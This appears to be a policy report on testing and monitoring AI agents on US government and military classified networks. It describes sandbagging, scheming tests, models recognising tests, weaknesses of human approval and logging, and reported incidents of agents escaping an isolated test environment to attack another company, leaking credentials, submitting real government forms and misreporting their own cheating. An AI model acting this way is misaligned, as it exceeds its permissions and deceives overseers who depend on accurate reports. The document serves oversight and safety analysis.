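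Participation is voluntary. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part, and the framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive".

The order sets up a test of one capability, hacking. The results are relevant to alignment because a misaligned model would do far more damage if it were good at hacking. Misalignment could also make the results wrong, since a model might deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. If it did, the agency would conclude that the model was fairly harmless and might give it wider access.

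Keeping test questions secret makes a good score harder to fake, because developers cannot train a model on them, but it also prevents developers from checking whether the questions are sound. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the National Security Agency both helps to set the standard and judges who meets it. The memo proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory run the tests and report that a model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The agency would still make the final decision. The arrangement would make errors easier to catch, though adding another organization would take time.

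The government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and by November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. CAISI may be running alignment tests that it does not publish, but outsiders, including foreign allies that want to use the same models, have no way to find out.

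### British testing

Britain's AISI publishes alignment tests, including studies of models that cheat or carry out attacks beyond their assigned scope. It has roughly eight times CAISI's budget but, like CAISI, relies on developers to grant access voluntarily before release. AISI is a civilian institute, and its published results concern models in general and do not amount to approval of a particular version for use on a Ministry of Defence network.

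AISI's access to new models became less certain in September 2026. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US agencies had tested them (summarized in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had access to that model (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

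There is a reasonable case for the American request, since a government would want to repair its own systems before others learn what a new model can break into. But as a result, the government with the better record of publishing alignment results may see the models later, or not at all.

### Apollo's proposal to test for scheming

In October 2025, before Congress passed the act, Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research proposed a way to fit alignment tests into the Pentagon's existing two stages. They were responding to the government's AI Action Plan, which had told the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to revise their guidance on AI assurance. Apollo specializes in such tests, so it is not a neutral party, but the proposal is detailed enough to judge on its merits.

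Under one proposal, the tests would work like a background check. Investigators cannot prove that an applicant will be loyal, so they look for warning signs. The tests would likewise look for signs of scheming. They would cover at least eight kinds of behaviour. Six, including sabotage and disabling oversight, also appear in the 2026 memorandum on insider risk. The other two are sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and gaming the measure of success. Since a clean result does not prove that a model is safe, in further tests people would play a misaligned model and try to cause harm despite the agency's safeguards.

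The agency would do all this first in developmental testing and again in operational testing. The operational stage would begin with unclassified information, few permissions and low-stakes work such as document automation, and would expand gradually. If something suspicious happened, the model would go back to developmental testing. Testers could save the exact situation and run it thousands of times in simulation to learn what the model might have done next. Anthropic later did something similar when it replayed Mythos 5's attack.

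The agency would also set acceptable failure rates in advance, in its master plan. For the most dangerous uses, the rate could be zero. Pistillo and Stix concede that nobody can yet identify a precise threshold for scheming, so they treat the rates as a way to recognize clearly intolerable results and suggest erring on the strict side. Scheming is less worrying when a tester has told the model to pursue a goal at all costs than when the model schemes without any prompting.

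Finally, they suggest using contracts while the official guidance is still being written. The Pentagon's 2025 deals with the four developers were prototype agreements, and a company that completes a prototype successfully can receive a follow-on production contract. The Pentagon could write the failure rates into its definition of success, so that a company whose model schemed too often would lose the larger contract.

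### An example: an agent that searches documents

A hypothetical agent searches an archive, opens the relevant files and writes a summary with a list of what it read. It can read files but not change them. The agency worries that the agent might give a false account of what it searched, try to open a folder it isn't allowed to access, or show bias in what it leaves out. All numbers in this example are invented.

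| Data | Users | Pass condition | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock archive | Testers | No false accounts and no attempts on closed folders in 3,000 runs; no bias in omissions | Fix the cause, write new scenarios and start the count again |
| Unclassified files | 40 supply staff for a month | None of the three faults in 300 searches that staff repeat by hand | Return to the mock archive and recreate the failed search |
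| Secret files | 10 cleared analysts with one small archive | The same, with omissions no more common than on unclassified files | End access and recreate the failure in a mock archive inside the secret network |

The figure of 3,000 runs comes from a calculation. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is about 5%. An agency that sees 3,000 clean runs can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate in those conditions is below one in 1,000. Even a rate just under that limit may be too high. If staff run 2,000 searches a day, it would produce almost two failures daily.

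To look for bias, the testers plant one relevant memo in every run. In half the runs it recommends replacing the agent with a cheaper product, and in the other half it recommends replacing the firm that services the photocopiers. If the agent omitted the photocopier memo in 60 of 1,500 runs (4%) and the memo about itself in 135 of 1,500 (9%), chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap. The agent would still pass an ordinary accuracy test that allowed 10% omissions, because it omitted only 6.5% of the memos overall. It fails under this plan because the testers decided beforehand to compare the two halves.

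That result would not prove that the agent was protecting itself, because it might treat any text about AI products as advertising. The testers could check by planting a memo about replacing some other AI product. If the agent omitted that memo just as often, a clearer instruction might fix the problem. Either way, the agent should not move on to real files until somebody understands what caused the gap.

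With unclassified files, nobody knows the right answers in advance, so staff have to repeat a random sample of searches by hand. This is slow, and 300 searches without a failure only suggest a failure rate below about 1%, so this stage cannot confirm the low rate from the mock archive. It is mainly useful for revealing faults that the testers did not think to put in their scenarios. For example, a supply clerk might ask for a file that somebody moved in 2019, and the agent might invent its contents.

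Going back to developmental testing is harder once the files are secret. The record of a failed search contains secret text, so the testers cannot simply carry it to an unclassified laboratory or send it to the developer. They could recreate the search with invented documents, but the fault may disappear if it depended on a detail they left out. Otherwise they need a second test archive on the secret network, with cleared people to run it. An agency that hasn't arranged this beforehand will be tempted to reword the instructions and carry on once the fault goes away.

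If the agent passes with the small archive, the agency can gradually give it access to larger ones. The agency would need to run new tests before letting the agent edit files or send messages, because these tests didn't cover either action. It would also need to retest before using a new version of the model.

### Delay, staff and tests that models recognize

Pentagon leaders would object first to the delay, and with reason, since the month with unclassified files in the example would by itself use up Hegseth's 30 days. Access before release would help, and the June executive order already provides for some, but only to test hacking. Another option is to start a new version on low-stakes work while the older, tested version keeps its wider permissions. Users would get the new model quickly, though not for the tasks where they might want it most.

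Much of the work also takes less effort with repetition. A computer can run 3,000 searches of a mock archive quickly, and an agency can reuse the archive's basic design for each new model. Checking by hand still takes as much effort each time, and it requires subject experts with clearances, who have other jobs to do.

Staffing may be the tighter limit. CAISI receives $10 million a year for all its work, while the Federation of American Scientists estimates that the independent cyber assessments it proposes would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI was short of staff early in 2026. Testing agents also takes more labour than testing chatbots, because an agent's final answer can look right even when the steps behind it were wrong. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is still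 no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for a task as simple as booking a flight.

Pistillo and Stix suggest tying contracts to test results. Companies at risk of losing a production contract would then have a strong incentive to train their models on scenarios like the ones in the test, and a model may pass without behaving any better elsewhere. OpenAI cautioned about a milder form of this problem with its own scope test for Astra. Using new, secret scenarios for each round would reduce the problem, but writing them also takes staff.

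The hardest objection is that a model may recognize a test and behave well because of it. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge this, and say that realistic traps are difficult to build and need constant updating. A model is most likely to recognize the test in the mock archive. The later stages use real files, which make recognition less likely, so they provide stronger evidence than their small samples suggest. However, any misbehaviour in those stages affects real work and real secrets. Even then, an agent with a small archive, few permissions and people repeating its searches might infer that it was still being tested. If it behaved well for that reason, the agency would find out only by continuing to check its behaviour after granting it wider access.

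## What has been observed in models and agents already in use

Government staff already use models and agents every day, and a few facts about how these systems behave are public. Most come from the officials in charge, and some come from journalists' unnamed sources. Very few concern classified networks.

### Usage figures from GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's most detailed public figures are for its unclassified platform, GenAI.mil. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports that 1.3 million users wrote tens of millions of prompts in the platform's first five months, or roughly 15 to 70 prompts per user, one every two to ten days. In September the department's top AI officer said that more than 2 million people had used the platform in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Outsiders cannot check these counts, but there is little reason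 to doubt their general scale.

The number of agents is less certain. At the end of June, Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, put it at more than 100,000 (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). That seems lower than the "hundreds of thousands" the department announced in May. Staff may have deleted many agents in between, or officials may have counted different things.

Most of these agents are probably quite simple. Staff can use Google's tool to build an assistant that summarizes action items or drafts award submissions by describing it in ordinary language, without programming skills (ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* (2026)). The official who told Vincent that he could not build agents on the platform may not have counted such assistants as agents. Christina Dance, an adviser at the software company Workday, says the department uses its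 agents for paperwork and keeps them away from "the pointy end of the spear", according to MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*.

All these figures measure popularity. Public evidence about behaviour consists of little more than early comments from users, some of whom worried about invented facts, bias and the platform's reliance on stored Google search results (BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot You've Probably Never Heard Of*). Officials who praise particular agents usually cite speed. For example, MeriTalk reported that Captain Hetrick's team built an agent for the White House's World Cup task force that cut the time to produce an incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. He gave no error rate, so the time saved doesn't show whether the reports were accurate.

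Stanley also said the department was considering extending GenAI.mil to higher classification levels. If the department has counted errors on the unclassified platform, those counts would be a useful guide to what to expect at higher levels.

### Claude in military operations

Some information is public about how the military used Claude in classified work, but hardly any about how well Claude performed. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" during strikes on Iran. This is an opinion column relaying one newspaper's report, so it is modest evidence that Claude was used this way and no evidence on whether the targets were right.

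Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described the deployment in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Claude ran on top of existing software in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment and had no connection to weapons. Her description is compatible with the Journal's report, since a chatbot can suggest a target to an officer who then decides. Even if such a chatbot had caused no problems, that would be little evidence about the safety of agents that can change files or run code.

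### Army Cyber Command's agents

The fullest public account of agents working on a military network comes from Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command. In April 2026 the command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about eight to ten soldiers and civilians, to build agents for cyber jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By August, 17 teams of agents were searching the Department of Defense Information Network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026). On 12 October Eubank told an Army conference that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", according to The Vanguard USA, which cites DefenseScoop.

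The agents have had few opportunities to act outside their instructions. The task force trains them in a sandbox and has given them access to the Army's part of the network only gradually. People check the agents' work daily and retrain them where necessary before they move on to the next task. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. In October, a person was still overseeing all of the work. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) gives the same account of these limits. Eubank intends to loosen the limits gradually, and the Army is still working out which actions an agent may take in response to an attack.

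Eubank has direct knowledge of the program but also an interest in its success. His reported remarks do not include a definition of straying or the number of tasks the agents had completed. He must have meant something worse than an error, because in August he said that when an agent makes a mistake, staff teach it the right way and it retrains. If an agent scanned a computer outside its assigned area, that might count as either a mistake or straying.

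The daily checks may also be less thorough than they sound. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that speed, one day's output equals about three months of human work, and a person with a day to check it could redo only a small sample of the work. For some tasks, checking is much quicker than doing the work, such as confirming that a file the agent flagged is malicious, but finding a malicious file that the agent missed takes far longer.

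The record also contains little about frontier models. Eubank told DefenseScoop in August that the command had "purposely" avoided commercial ones, partly because of their cost. Good behaviour by agents that the Army built for narrow jobs and supervised closely is encouraging for that method of deployment, but it is not evidence about ChatGPT or Grok at IL6.

### The alleged coding agent on NIPRNet

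*Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) describes a WIRED story of 29 October 2026 based on unnamed sources. According to that story, an Accenture contractor had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies share. The system was on NIPRNet and held sensitive unclassified data. The contractor reportedly gave the agent login credentials so that it could write code and start cloud servers, which also gave it administrative access and let it bypass normal login security controls. The agent ran for two months before anyone identified it, and it appears to have sent the credentials, passwords and a map of NIPRNet to an outside website.

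Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations "to be without merit". IBTimes UK points out that the company did not name the investigators or make clear whether it was denying the connection and the transfer of data. The Pentagon declined to comment on its systems. TechRadar's *'It's 100 percent a national security threat'* calls the leak of credentials "confirmed", which is stronger than the wording in the other two summaries of the story. The allegations rest on one magazine's unnamed sources, the company's denial is incomplete, and no public document settles the matter.

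Even if every detail is true, the agent may not have been misaligned. It might have sent the credentials because the website was part of the job the contractor had given it, or because it misjudged what was safe. An attacker might also have been involved. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets federal technical standards, had flagged the website for a flaw that could let attackers feed instructions to a coding agent, though there is no public evidence that anyone exploited the flaw here. The clearest failure in this account is that the contractor chose to hand over the credentials, which is a familiar kind of insider risk.

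There is also no sign that the agent or an attacker reached a classified network, but Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, described an indirect danger to WIRED. Developers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to classified networks, and code that an agent wrote could "operate completely normally" on NIPRNet, then do something malicious once it is on a classified network. An air gap would not stop such code, because staff would carry it across themselves.

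### How outsiders learned of other incidents

The best documented case of agents escaping their limits became public because the agents attacked another company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models in an environment without internet access. According to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), the models exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities to move through OpenAI's internal network until they reached a computer with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face using stolen passwords and further vulnerabilities. OpenAI apparently learned of the break-in only about a week later, when Hugging Face described it publicly.

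In the first days after the disclosure, CNAS thought the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, after exchanging tens of thousands of messages and files on an unauthorized board. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Outsiders could correct the first account because the agents' activity had left records and OpenAI let METR examine them.

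A classified network might have equally good records, but victims would rarely be free to talk, because nearly all of them would belong to the government that runs the network. CNAS cites Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, who argues that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others, while incidents inside their own systems can stay hidden. One OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally.

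According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega*, Anthropic asked a model in an internal test to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy did not work, so the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the real, public State Department website between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were not compromised. This is a brief secondhand account, but the behaviour resembles what AISI saw when it gave agents tasks they could not complete.

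### Who would learn of an incident on a classified network

Suppose an agent on a secret network cannot open a folder it needs, finds an administrator's saved password and uses it to get in. The analyst who set the task sees only a finished report. Three weeks later, a system administrator notices the odd login and tells the unit's security office. Someone at the operator, meaning the unit or agency that runs the agent, then has to decide whether to treat the event as a security breach or as a software fault, which might go no further than the help desk.

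A contractor that runs the system may have a duty to report. According to IBTimes UK, a Pentagon procurement rule gives contractors 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect their systems, protected defence information or critical support for operations. It is unclear whether the rule applied to the Accenture case. Use of a stolen password would fit such a rule fairly well, but an agent that left inconvenient facts out of a summary would not have breached any system, so a contractor could easily conclude it had nothing to report.

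An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a department or agency, can examine classified logs and question staff. But inspectors usually start from a complaint or a planned audit, so someone must first suspect a problem or choose AI as an audit topic.

Congressional committees depend even more on what the agency tells them. The National Security Act requires intelligence agencies to keep the intelligence committees informed of significant intelligence failures, but an agency must first recognize a failure and judge it significant. Members who hear about an incident in a classified briefing cannot repeat it in public. AI may also have drafted some of what they read, since Pentagon officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to generate reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). This may be harmless for a routine report if someone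 checks the facts, but it is a bad idea to leave a model to write a report on how well the department's models behave.

A developer might not learn how its model is used on a classified network. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January 2026, Anthropic had to ask Palantir whether the operation had used its model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called the question routine, but that the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a sign that the company might cut off their access. Michael said the episode made the Pentagon's leaders realize how much they depended on one supplier. A developer that wants to keep a customer may conclude that it is safer not to ask how its model was used.

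TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* relays a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers work at the National Security Agency, where they guide its use of Mythos and adapt the model for particular purposes. The agency would neither confirm nor deny this. Engineers in that position could notice and help fix a fault that the agency's own staff missed, but secrecy rules would probably stop them from describing it to most of their colleagues at Anthropic, including those who train the next model.

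In a letter of 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth ten questions about the May agreements and requested answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible. She wanted the full contract terms and the safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons. She also asked whether the department used AI in any military context without human oversight, and how it validated AI-generated targeting information. She complained that the department had cited only the amount of use as evidence of success.

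It is unclear whether Hegseth replied. None of the ten questions was about whether a model had misbehaved or what happened next, so even a complete reply could have omitted every incident. It would be better to ask how many times staff had suspended a model or reduced its permissions because of something it did, and who found the problem. Hegseth could answer with a few numbers, without revealing any operation. Once Democrats take control of Congress, their committee chairs could back such questions with subpoenas.

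The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would require disclosure of significant AI risks and incidents. CNAS supports the bill and argues for it mainly by citing incidents inside AI companies. It is unclear whether the bill would cover a government agency's own use of a model on a classified network.

### What silence proves

There is no public report of a misaligned model doing serious harm on a classified network. How reassuring that is depends on how often the models run, how likely someone is to detect an incident and how likely the agency is to make it public.

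If testers catch every failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs is about 3/n, so 3,000 clean searches of the mock archive pointed to a rate below one in 1,000. In real use, an agency knows what its own staff have found, whether or not it is published, but they detect each incident only with some probability d. The upper bound after n runs with no detected incident therefore rises to about 3/(nd).

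| Chance of detecting an incident (d) | 95% upper bound on the rate after 10,000 runs with none seen |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 3.3 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 6 in 10,000 |
| 20% | 15 in 10,000 |
| 2% | 150 in 10,000 |

At 2,000 runs a day, a rate of 15 in 10,000 would mean three incidents daily.

The value of d depends on the kind of incident. The Vanguard USA reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the Army's monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%. An agent that attacked other machines might stand out almost as clearly as a human intruder. An agent that used its own valid login and left one memo out of a summary would look normal, and d might be 2% or lower. An agency should therefore calculate a separate bound for each kind of incident and expect weak bounds for incidents that are hard to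 detect.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how strong Eubank's statement is as evidence. Suppose each of the 17 teams had completed one independent task a day for 60 days (an invented figure), for a total of 1,020 tasks. If the checks caught every case of straying, the true rate would probably be below 0.3%, and if they caught half, below 0.6%. Either rate would be respectable for closely supervised agents but too high for unsupervised ones that do thousands of tasks a day.

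These bounds also assume that the runs are independent, but runs by copies of one model doing similar work are not. If 10,000 runs covered only 500 distinct situations, the bound with perfect detection would be closer to 60 in 10,000 than to 3 in 10,000. A fault that depends on a rare trigger might not appear in any of the runs.

For the public, the bound also depends on r, the chance that the agency publishes an incident it has detected, and becomes 3/(ndr). With 10,000 runs, a detection rate of 20% and a publication rate of 5%, public silence rules out only incident rates above 3%. On a classified network, r could be close to zero and outsiders don't know n, so public silence provides almost no evidence that the rate is low.

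An older case, which did not involve AI, shows how long such silence can last. For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon computer systems. The cleared Americans assigned to escort them often lacked the skills to understand what the engineers were doing. People involved had warned Microsoft about the risk, but former government officials had never heard of the arrangement until reporters asked them about it for ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*. Outsiders could also ask about these systems more easily than they could about a secret network.

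An agency can learn more from a lack of reported faults in its own systems than the public can, because it can count its runs and estimate d by planting known faults among real results and seeing how many its staff and software find.

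## Monitoring and limiting agents inside a secure network

Agencies can start from existing security practice to catch misbehaving AI agents and limit the damage they do before they are caught. US agencies have monitored people on classified networks for over a decade, and in 2026 American and allied cyber agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents. But the monitoring rules cover people rather than AI agents, and the joint guidance does not discuss classified networks or air gaps.

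### Rules for people and guidance for agents

In October 2011, President Obama ordered federal agencies to set up insider-threat programs for their classified networks. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) includes the order and the 2012 minimum standards for these programs. Agencies must be able to monitor user activity on every classified network.

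*How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (National Insider Threat Task Force, 2017) says that for user activity monitoring, an agency must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens and the full content of applications such as email, follow a file after someone renames or moves it, and attribute all of this to a specific user. These tools would capture only part of an AI agent's work, because an agent often calls other software directly, without typing or opening a window. A keystroke log might include an analyst's question but none of the 50 steps the agent took to answer it.

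In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. One of the six, the War Department's National Security Agency, described the guidance as covering the defence sector (NSA, 2026). Another, the US civilian cyber agency CISA, announced it on 1 May (CISA, 2026), the same day the War Department announced its agreements for IL6 and IL7.

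Taken literally, the advice would rule out almost any agent that reads secret files. The Pentagon may have its own unpublished rules for agents. The NSA also issued guidance in 2024 for owners of national security systems that run AI from outside developers, according to CSIAC, a Pentagon-sponsored information centre. An agency that gives agents access to secret data can still adopt the safeguards in the joint guidance, but it cannot claim that the six agencies endorsed the deployment.

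### Identity and permissions

The six agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and keeping a registry of approved agents. The network then refuses any agent not in the registry. Without a separate identity, an agent works under somebody's login, and its actions appear in the log as that person's. Tying the identity to a model version and a task would also help on a classified network. If three copies of an agent tried to open forbidden folders on the same day, the security office could immediately see whether they share a version.

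An agent's permissions should cover only what its task requires and expire when the task ends. The system should check them at every request, because a permission that was appropriate at the start may not be an hour later. The joint guidance illustrates the danger of broad permissions with a fictional purchasing agent that has access to finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because they show a trusted agent taking these actions.

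Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with high privileges that carries out requests for someone with lower ones. An agent on a secret network could become one without any attacker. Suppose ten projects share an agent that can read all their files. An analyst cleared for one project asks a broad question, and the answer includes facts from the other nine. To prevent this, the system should open a file only if both the agent and the person who set the task have permission to read it.

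Of the measures in this section, narrow permissions have the strongest public support, because they work whatever the model is trying to do and don't rely on anyone detecting misbehavior. In AISI's July test, agents were able to attack real people because AISI had given them internet access. But permissions are only as reliable as the software that enforces them, and OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment without internet access by exploiting unknown vulnerabilities. Permissions also don't stop an agent from misusing files it is allowed to read.

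### Conclusions more sensitive than their sources

Permissions usually apply to one file or database at a time, but an agent can combine several permitted sources into something more sensitive than any of them. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at Broadcom, illustrated this with the hypothetical readiness forecast that MeriTalk reported. Each dataset behind the forecast is suitably protected, yet no single document contains the assessment. Broadcom sells security products, but the problem is old in intelligence work. A human analyst can make the same inference, though an agent can make it in seconds for anyone who asks.

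Setting rules in advance for every combination of datasets is hard because four datasets can be combined in 11 ways, and 20 in more than a million. An agency could instead check each answer before it leaves the agent, and hold any that describes a weakness across several units until a classification officer has reviewed it. The log would need the same protection because it also contains the answer, and an answer that belongs at a higher classification than the network can't be logged there either.

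### Complete action logs

A useful log records the request, every file opened, every command, the agent's written reasoning, the result and any approvals. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) already lists many events that agencies should be able to trace to a user, including deleted files, changed privileges, exports and attempts to disable the audit system.

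Some warning signs on that list need adjusting for agents. Privileged access after hours is suspicious for an employee but normal for an agent that runs all night. The list also needs new signs, such as an agent repeatedly trying different ways to reach a file after being denied access.

An agent must not be able to alter the record of its own actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In another of their fictional cases, someone asks an agent to install a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

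They also recommend comparing what an agent says it intends with what it does. The operating system's record is better evidence than the agent's own account, because models in AISI's study were unreliable at reporting their own cheating.

More logging is not always better. The six agencies warn that agents produce long, repetitive logs that make it hard to find anything meaningful. A log also cannot show why an agent did something. If an agent opened 12 reports and cited 11, a reviewer can see the omission but must read the uncited report to judge whether leaving it out mattered.

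### Approval before irreversible steps

The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which steps need a person's approval. The joint guidance gives system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records as examples of such steps. It recommends rating actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

Approval should also take a form that the agent cannot produce or misread. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission. It would be safer to withhold the necessary credential from the agent until a named officer releases it for one action. The six agencies recommend such "just-in-time" credentials for high-impact steps.

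Requiring an officer to approve requests only works if the officer has time to think. At two minutes each, 200 requests would take an officer almost seven hours, and by the afternoon the officer would probably be approving them by habit. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of the Australian government's technical standard, describes a lighter "human-on-the-loop" model, in which the system runs by itself while people watch and intervene when needed. This model suits work that people can undo but is poorly suited to deletion or disclosure, because an agent may have finished before the person watching understands what it is doing.

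An agency can require fewer approvals by making more of an agent's steps reversible. The agent could move a file to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting it. It could also prepare database changes for someone to accept in a batch instead of editing the database itself.

The public evidence for human approval is encouraging but limited. When Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a public project, a volunteer's refusal stopped it. Army Cyber Command still had a person overseeing all its agents' work in October. Neither case shows how well a busy officer would judge hundreds of routine requests.

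### Withdrawing access

If an agent misbehaves, the agency needs to be able to stop it quickly. A July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends ways to interrupt or halt agents, among other controls. The joint guidance goes further and recommends rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and a way to return to an earlier version that worked.

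Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to decide beforehand which behaviours disqualify a model from access, and what containment and formal review should follow. They base this on the continuous vetting of cleared staff. The analogy is sensible, but they offer no monitoring data to show how well it would work for models. An important difference is that a fault in a model affects every copy, whereas revoking a clearance removes only one person. If one copy steals a password, the security office must decide whether to suspend that copy, all copies doing similar work or the whole version. Suspending the version is the safest choice, but it may stop the work of several thousand people.

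The Pentagon's removal of Claude is still unfinished after six months, which shows how slow withdrawal can be once people depend on a model. This is a planned change of supplier, and an emergency would leave less time. An agency that cannot work without a model will hesitate to switch it off, so it should keep a tested replacement ready, such as the previous version with fewer permissions.

Other parts of the insider-threat system apply less well to models. Cleared employees sign an agreement acknowledging that the agency monitors them, and they see a reminder in a network banner. A similar notice might make a model behave better too, but the agency would then learn less about how the model behaves when nothing indicates that it is being monitored.

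Investigators also use personnel records to interpret odd behaviour. An employee who suddenly opens files about a new country may have a new job. The nearest equivalents for an agent are its task order, version history and test results, many of which the developer holds. Colleagues can help detect problems with both employees and agents. The *Insider Threat Guide* describes espionage cases in which co-workers had noticed suspicious conduct but mentioned it only after an arrest. Analysts who use an agent every day may notice that its reports have become unusually selective, but they need to know whom to tell.

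### What an air gap adds and takes away

An air gap forces outgoing material through a person or an approved transfer, where the agency can check for leaks. But it doesn't separate agents on the same network from one another. They could leave login details for each other in a shared folder, much as agents did online in AISI's July test, so the agency still needs barriers inside the network.

The air gap may also keep the developer from monitoring and updating the model. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can look for misuse across millions of conversations and install a fix within hours. OpenAI's promised cloud classifiers would preserve some of this ability, but on a fully sealed system the agency has to run its own monitoring and bring in each update by hand.

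Dave Wajsgras, chief executive of Everfox, warns in The Hacker News that models can work with stale information if new data and models reach classified networks too slowly, or with poisoned content if nobody inspects what comes in. His company sells products for moving data between such networks, but agencies do face this trade-off. If a developer discovered that its agents sometimes skip an approval step, and inspecting the fix took three weeks, the agency would be running a version with a known fault during that time.

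A warning about a fault can reach the agency before a fix does. The developer could describe the fault in a short notice, and the agency could reduce the affected agents' permissions the same day without installing anything. The agency would have a harder time reporting faults to the developer, because a log that shows what went wrong probably contains classified information. The developer may therefore never receive the details it needs to fix the fault in the next version.

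### Who may read the logs

A log of an agent's work on secret files is itself secret. Its reviewers must have a clearance and a "need to know", meaning their duties require that information. The most sensitive material is kept in compartments, which are open only to people approved for that subject. A compartment with 30 members might not include anyone who understands how agents fail, and the agency's best AI specialist might not have access.

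According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, agencies have had difficulty installing systems to monitor people's activity in special access programs, which are among the most closely held parts of government. Some agencies have added local auditing tools to compensate. AI agents in these programs would probably get the weakest monitoring while handling some of the most sensitive data.

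Monitoring can also be missed when organizations share responsibility for it. One agency often uses a classified network that another runs, and the guide calls for a written agreement on who monitors what. According to the guide, people often wrongly assume that the agency supplying the network connection must also monitor the users, but that agency may not be able to see into the connected systems at all. Using an agent also involves a cloud company and a model developer. Unless somebody writes down who reviews the agent's logs, each of the four organizations could reasonably assume that another is doing it.

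The guide recommends moving monitoring data from several networks into one protected enclave, where analysts can follow a user across all of them and see patterns more easily. This could help even more with agents, since copies in different compartments may have the same fault. But a monitor that reads every compartment also holds a copy of the agency's most sensitive work in one place. It would be among the most attractive targets on the network for a spy, and a misaligned model used as the monitor would have more access than any agent it watched.

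One compromise would be to keep the logs inside each compartment and send only brief alerts to a central office. From an alert, the office might learn that an agent running version 4.1 had tried three times to open a closed folder, but not which folder. It could then see that five compartments had reported the same behaviour in a week. This works for forbidden actions, which are easy to count, but works poorly for biased summaries, because nobody can recognize the bias without reading the content.

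### Lawful work that looks like misconduct

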